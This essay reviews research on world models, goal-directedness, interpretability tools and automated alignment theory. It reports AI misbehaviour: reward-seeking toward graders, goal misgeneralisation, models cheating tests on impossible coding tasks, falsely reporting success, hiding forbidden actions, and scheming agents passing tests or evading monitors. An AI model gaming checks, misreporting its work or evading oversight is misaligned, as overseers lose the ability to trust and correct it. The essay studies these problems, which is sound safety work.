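In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as evidence against this view. But the theorem concerns the agent's policy, the complete rule that maps each history and goal to an action, and information can be recoverable from a policy without being stored anywhere as a model.

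The researcher has to do a lot of work to recover the model. The small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 trials per goal, finding the switching point for each combination takes about seven well-chosen questions, or 14,000 in total. On any one of these goals, the agent's network only needs to work out which of two actions to take first. The researcher gets the probability by comparing the answers to many questions, so the proof doesn't require the network's activations to contain it at any moment.

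An agent could in principle look up its first action in a table, but the table would need 200,000 entries for these goals, while a world model needs only 2,000 numbers. It is therefore plausible that a network with limited capacity would represent the probabilities and calculate its choices from them. This argument is about efficiency and isn't part of the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

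Finding out what a network represents requires examining its internals. Richens and Everitt cite a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a linear representation of the board in its activations, and when they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This shows that the network uses the representation, whereas the work on fractal belief states in a transformer's residual stream showed only that a representation was present. The Othello result is evidence that the network represents the state of the game, but not that it models what each action would do.

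*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, and trains a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work. Richens and colleagues also think the theorem favours designs with explicit world models. But the theorem alone doesn't imply this. If every sufficiently capable agent acquires a world model however it is trained, designers may not need to build one in, and the bitter lesson would suggest letting the agent learn it in training. Experiments are needed to show which approach scales better.

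The theorem fits Sutton's complexity claim rather well. The theorem is short, but the model it guarantees contains a number for every possible transition, so the model is as complicated as the environment.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

Theorems about competent agents don't predict which of these agents training will produce, or what an agent will do before it becomes competent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It replaces the loss in Watanabe's free energy formula with the regret, the average reward of the best policy minus that of the current one, and counts episodes instead of data points. The formula then predicts sudden switches from simple policies with high regret to more complex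 ones with low regret, where the local learning coefficient λ again measures complexity. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same start, which is true when each action has only one possible result but often false when results depend on chance.

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In 40% of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They chose settings that most often produced three distinct stages, and estimated λ in 25 networks:

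| What the mouse does | Average λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Heads straight for the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ rose, as predicted. Under some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle stage. During the last stage, λ also drifted down although the behaviour hardly changed, similar to the unexplained falls in λ in small transformers. As in those experiments, the theory describes a posterior, and how this relates to gradient descent is still an open problem.

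The middle stage matters for safety because a developer who stopped training there would have a mouse that seems to want the corner, though the reward was always for the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. If the cheese is in the corner in every episode, the mouse never gets past this stage, because nothing in training distinguishes the two goals. λ shows that one policy is more complex than another, but not what goal either policy pursues. Elliott and colleagues recognised the stages by comparing the mouse's moves with descriptions they had written themselves, and nobody has such descriptions for a large language model.

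### Models that try to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for reward-seeking by changing what they believe. A reward-seeker is a model that aims for whatever it believes its grader rewards. The method is like moving a piece of cheese to find out whether a mouse wants the cheese or the corner where it used to be.

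If a model adopts a coding style after researchers convince it that its grader prefers that style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users want that style too. To distinguish these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents stating as fact that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. When they applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, the later versions sided more with the grader.

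This is direct evidence about a goal in a frontier model, but the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One person did the replication during a course, and Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks won't always produce reward-seekers.

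Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues report testing it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

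Training in varied environments could favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one environment, as an invented example shows. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earns the reward in that round's environment. Working out what the grader will reward succeeds in every environment, and each environment also has a trick that works only there. After 20 rounds in a single environment, its trick and the general strategy have both doubled 20 times, so the trick keeps any head start it had. If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick doubles only twice. The general strategy still doubles 20 times, so its weight grows by a factor of about 260,000 relative to each trick.

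An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, has the same tendency. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates, and the relationship is roughly a power law. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training could similarly favor a policy that always acquires resources, even if it has higher regret. Acquiring resources helps in many environments, and such a policy might be simpler than one tailored to each environment. They haven't tested this. If either argument is right, developers face a trade-off, because the varied training they rely on to make agents generally capable could also make agents seek reward or resources.

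### No agreed definition of a goal

A trait in these studies is anything researchers can recognise and count, so they can measure how training changes its frequency without deciding what a goal is. The definition of a goal is much less settled than that of a world model. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* begins with the question of what kind of thing a goal is. Theorists usually answer that it is a utility function, but they disagree about whether that function applies to the outcomes of bets, to states of the world or to whole histories. Human goals seem instead to be about the latent variables in people's own world models. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward among the field's dogmas.

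The theorem about general agents doesn't help identify an agent's goals because it takes them as given. A researcher tells the agent what to achieve and learns about the environment from the agent's choices. Inferring goals from choices is harder. Richens and colleagues note that theorems in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Recovering a reward function from behaviour also requires knowing the best policy in several environments, even when the researcher knows how those environments work.

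*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, based on an idea of Dennett's. Roughly, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps to predict what it does. If a maze has two passages, a mouse that picks the one with the cheese half the time scores zero for the goal of reaching the cheese, and a mouse that always picks it gets the highest score. The paper defines the measure for a known utility function and extends it to unknown ones. But if the cheese is always in the left passage, "reach the cheese" and "go left" predict the same behaviour, so the score can't distinguish them.

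*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) recommends measuring goal-directedness in safety evaluations, but calls its own work preliminary and says reliable evaluations will need substantial further research. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. That seems too strong, since Højmark and colleagues measured which of two authorities a model sided with. But their method requires someone to specify both authorities in advance.

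A network's beliefs are easier to study than its goals because researchers can check them against correct answers from the environment. They can compare a recovered probability with the true one, or a transformer's activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer. There is no such answer against which to check a proposed description of a network's goal, so researchers can only test it by changing the situation and seeing whether it still predicts what the network does, and the situations that matter most for safety may be too dangerous to set up.

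## Whether understanding of networks can grow with computation

Ji and colleagues had to work out by hand how Pythia-1B matches brackets, and that is one task in a model about a thousandth the size of the largest ones today. If every new model needs as much work, the people who study networks will fall further behind each year. The bitter lesson then returns as an objection to ways of understanding AI, although Sutton wrote about ways of building it. Three premises make the case:

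1. The networks people most need to understand grow with computation.
2. Understanding that rests on human labour does not.
3. Tools for inspecting networks that are themselves trained do improve with computation.

These premises would imply that theory-led understanding falls behind trained tools, as hand-written chess knowledge fell behind search and learning.

### What grows and who does the work

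Larger networks aren't always harder to understand. Many researchers came to believe that networks have too few neurons for the concepts they learn, so they represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. If so, researchers have to separate those concepts before studying a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for this. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, also reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis.

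Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell whether such findings hold for companies' unpublished architectures.

Even if every neuron were legible, reading a large network would still take a lot of labour. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each neuron accounts for 20,000 of them, which makes 50 million neurons. At a minute per neuron, one person would need about 400 years of full-time work to read them all.

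A general theory doesn't have this problem. Researchers can apply maximal update parameterisation to a wider network without a new derivation. Labour grows with the model only when the understanding consists of facts about that particular model. The premise about labour is therefore a much bigger problem for theories of learned content than for coarse laws of training. It also assumes that people do the labour. If AI agents can reliably label neurons and run experiments, more computation can supply more labour, and the premise fails.

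Training a tool for studying networks improves its score on the objective its designers chose, but a better score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the networks better.

### Methods with safe limits

*The Sweet Lesson* draws on the bitter lesson to argue that solutions to AI safety should themselves improve as computation grows. Hoogland gives several examples. In debate, two AI assistants argue against each other, and longer, deeper debates should give more reason to trust the outcome. In AI control, a red team tries to get harmful actions past a blue team's safeguards, and the longer they play, the better they can estimate the chance that a scheming model would succeed after release. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and its estimates should approach the correct answer with more computation.

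A commenter asked what was new about this, since safety researchers already talked about "scalable oversight". Hoogland replied that the phrase refers to overseeing systems more capable than people. Methods for doing so often improve with more computation, Hoogland said, but researchers had hoped for that improvement without stating it or making it a requirement.

More computation helps only if it moves a method toward a good result. Another commenter gave the example of training a language model against a reward model. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the quality people want eventually falls. A larger reward model reduces the gap between the score and that quality.

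Hoogland therefore gives theorists the job of working out where a method ends up with enough computation and data, and experimenters the job of checking whether the theory's assumptions hold. This division of labour comes from a talk by Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. For debate, a theorist would ask whether the best strategies in the game are honest, and an experimenter would ask whether trained debaters reach those strategies.

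Theories of ideal agents also dealt with limits, with logical induction describing a limit of prediction and functional decision theory meant to describe a limit of decision-making. Hoogland now proposes studying the limits of procedures that developers already use, but *The Sweet Lesson* treats the older work as still relevant because continued scaling could bring real systems close to the ideal sooner than expected.

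None of this requires the theory to grow. Suppose a method puts a yes-or-no question to many AI judges and takes the majority answer. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. One short theorem covers any number of judges, so the method can use more computation while the theorem that guarantees its accuracy stays the same. Susceptibilities are meant to work differently, because more sampling should reveal finer detail about a particular network, so the understanding itself has to grow.

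A theorem that certifies a method largely avoids the problem of human labour, since nobody has to prove it again for the next model. But its guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. If all the judges share a misconception that makes them wrong together on 10% of questions, adding more judges cannot raise their accuracy above 90%. Similarly, the theorem behind the local learning coefficient is correct, but the sampler, at its usual settings, left the part of Pythia-1B's parameter space to which the theorem applies.

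### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders start from the theory that each activation is made up of a few features, and use training to find those features. Developers have steadily improved the accuracy with which sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether the features help with a practical task.

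The task was probing, or training a small classifier to read a fact from a model's activations. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another, and recorded activations from Gemma-2-9B. The main baseline was a logistic regression on the raw activations. The autoencoder probe was a logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. If the features match real concepts, selecting them first should help most when examples are scarce or labels are unreliable.

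Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new examples. When autoencoder probes were among the options, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 datasets and got slightly worse results on average than without them. The autoencoder probes also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than plain probes when the test text differed from the training text.

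An earlier study by other researchers found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show that a weak comparison can produce such a result. Their first probes used only the last token of each text, but a probe can also combine information from all the tokens.

| Comparison | Datasets on which the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|
| Both probes read the last token | 2.2% |
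| The autoencoder probe reads all tokens, the plain probe only the last | 19.6% |
| Both may use all tokens | 8.7% |

A feature that looks like a concept can turn out to represent something closer to an expression in one language. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

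The features' one apparent success was on a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a single feature beat the plain probe on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate on the whole corrected test set, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The plain probe had also helped reveal the labelling errors.

Neither larger autoencoders nor newer designs helped probes much. Probes were hardly any better with autoencoders of a million features than with those of about 16,000. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, results trended slightly upward, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced a design that clearly beat earlier autoencoders on one standard benchmark but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets.

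These results are evidence against the theory behind sparse autoencoders and against the idea that a trained tool becomes more useful as its own score improves. Kantamneni and colleagues don't treat them as settling whether the whole approach works, since even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. A plain probe also needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody has thought to look for.

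Both kinds of tool can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect examples from probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

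### Turning activations into text

Subhash Kantamneni later helped lead the development of a very different tool at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text and the other to turn that text back into the activation. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers count an explanation as good if the second copy can accurately reconstruct the activation from it.

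The score is

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score is 0 for a tool that always guesses the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. After initial training on summaries of the text the model was reading, the tools scored 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. For example, if 1,000 steps gave 0.50 and 2,000 gave 0.55, 4,000 would give about 0.60.

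This is close to what the bitter lesson recommends. The researchers built in a general objective and let training find the explanations, without having to assume that features are directions or that only a few are active at once. The explanations turned out to be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, they suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, the researchers asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and the agents did better with the tool than without it.

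The explanations can also be false. If a text mentions a dynasty, the tool may name a specific king who isn't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They also edited an explanation to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation, which changed the plan about half the time.

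Hoogland's question about limits applies here. A text that listed the numbers in the activation would allow perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. Two models trained together could also develop a private code. In practice, the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far keep the text readable, but the objective itself doesn't reward truth or readability. With enough computation, a text that isn't an explanation could therefore score highest. This is why trained tools need theory, even if theory contributed little to their design.

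In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey judges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

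This is strong evidence for the objection, because the team had more experience than almost anyone with the approach it was leaving. But the decision also reflects urgency. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's words may miss more. Lindsey also says researchers need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. A team that needs results within 18 months can sensibly drop a project that might succeed in ten years. Cammarata looked at much of the same history and became more optimistic about studying mechanisms directly.

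### Models trained to be interpretable

Developers could avoid the difficulty by training models to be easier to understand. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents results from a company that does this. It labels the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and adds a module just before the network's last step. The module splits the network's internal vector into three parts:

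vector = known concepts + concepts the model discovered + remainder

The last step is linear, so each part's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly. Guide Labs measures how well the module detects the labelled concepts, how separate the known and discovered parts are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the learned concepts match their labels. It fits each measure with

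measure = e ± A × C^(−β)

where C is the training computation and e is the value the measure approaches. All four measures improved over a thousandfold range of computation. When the company used the curves to forecast results for a model with 8 billion parameters, three came out close to the forecast and the fourth was better. Larger models detected and separated concepts more accurately, and more data brought the concepts closer to their human meanings.

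If this holds up, it contradicts the assumption that understanding must fall behind as models grow. But it is a company's claim about its own training method, models and measures. Some of the measures are also close to what the training rewards, so their improvement resembles the usual fall in a network's loss. The arithmetic of the last step is exact, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers detect a concept.

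Independent evidence on models trained in the ordinary way is less encouraging. For instance, Gordon and colleagues' search for clusters of tokens seemed to lose resolution in larger models. A method that builds concepts into models is also vulnerable to the bitter lesson in its original form, because those models must compete with ordinary ones, whose developers don't have to supply a list of 33,000 concepts.

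### A $160 million bet on automated theory

If human labour limits progress in theory, theorists could try to automate that labour. Resolution, which Timaeus's leaders helped to found, is the largest attempt so far. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461*, and aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computation it needs. The full grant is more than 60 times Timaeus's 2025 budget.

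Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can safely test it. These could come from a better science of deep learning or from asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a training method's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low when quantities such as data and training time are large enough. Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks.

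Its founders think the theories they started with are incomplete in complementary ways. Singular learning theory might identify the "knobs", such as the moments in training when an intervention has the most effect, but not how to set them. Methods such as debate might supply the settings, but an outcome that is safe in theory doesn't help if training never reaches it.

They also argue that theory makes research easier to automate. AI agents can produce far more ideas and experiments than people can check, so research is limited by the ability to tell real progress from apparent progress. In Resolution's words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Attempting a proof can also serve as a second filter after an experiment. Suppose that one in 100 machine-generated ideas is right, and that an experiment passes 90% of right ideas and 10% of wrong ones. Only 8% of the ideas that pass are right.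 If an attempt at a proof then filters those ideas equally well, and its errors are unrelated to the experiment's, 45% of the ideas that pass both are right.

The condition about unrelated errors matters because if the experiment and the proof both use the same bad definition of honesty, an idea can pass both and still be wrong. Resolution accepts that its proofs will be about toy versions of real systems, so even a formal proof will leave something for experiments to test.

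Past work gives little basis for predicting success. Resolution acknowledges that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers do deep learning at frontier scale. Maximal update parameterisation shows that abstract theory can influence the training of large models, but it came from industry and wasn't about safety. Resolution's founders say that all their bets could fail, in which case they would try to show convincingly why alignment is hard.

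### Research that looks right

Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, also helped write one of the most detailed warnings about automated research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps judge whether the next is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but false assurances even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

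They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones with no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, are easy to supervise because anyone can check the answer. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a laboratory test of a model's honesty implies about its behaviour after release.

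Training agents on human approval could make matters worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. They also cite developers' own measurements from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but that may change as tasks become harder to verify.

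Papers that report their results correctly can still add up to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be scheming or not, and it passes ten tests, each reported in a different paper. A safe agent always passes each test, and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, in which case a schemer would pass every one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%.

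Physics has recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first clear sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such tasks. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill transfers, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Current methods for breaking judgements into parts don't handle correlated evidence well. Training on easier tasks requires a way to predict how training generalises, and they suggest learning theory as one place to look for it. This is circular, because researchers want automation to produce the theory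 but need the theory to know when to trust the automation.

Some claims about generalisation can be checked by experiment. A theory can predict what a small network will do after retraining on altered data, and anyone can test the prediction by retraining the network. Wang and Murfet did this with nested brackets. Automated theorists could therefore make progress on small networks before anyone has to trust their judgement about large ones. Whether a theory that works on small networks will hold for a system more capable than its examiners remains a matter of judgement.

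### Proofs and definitions

When Resolution launched, its founders cited AI's recent disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems have since settled more famous problems. These results seriously weaken the premise that theory can't grow with computation, because they show that computation can now be used to find difficult proofs, one of a theorist's scarcest skills.

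They are weaker evidence about choosing what to prove. Erdős's problem already had a precise statement, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as an answer. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says models can't yet match the best human researchers at this kind of judgement. It expects its own work to be more like people and coding agents gradually building something large together than like a solo attempt at a list of clear problems.

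The history of natural latents illustrates the difference. With Lorell's guidance, language models found the proof that people had failed to find, but people had invented both kinds of natural latent and decided that the relation between them was worth knowing.

A proof checker can't check whether a definition is a good one. Suppose someone defines an honest system as one that never states what it believes to be false. A computer could verify a proof that some training method always produces honest systems in this sense. But if the method did so by producing systems that mislead people with carefully chosen truths, or that say nothing at all, the proof would be correct but useless for safety.

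Machines may be able to learn to choose definitions. Long proofs often need new concepts, and a good definition can make theorems shorter or predictions more accurate. Both effects can be measured, so search and learning could improve on them. For example, researchers can test a definition of a belief state against activations from networks whose training data they designed. Definitions of a goal, of deception or of safety are harder to score because people don't agree on what a successful definition would have to predict.

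Nobody can yet explain why Lorell's result is true, which also raises the question of what people would gain from automated theory. A proof of that kind might be enough to certify a training method. But someone would still have to judge whether its definitions and assumptions fit the system being trained, and more computer checking would not settle that.
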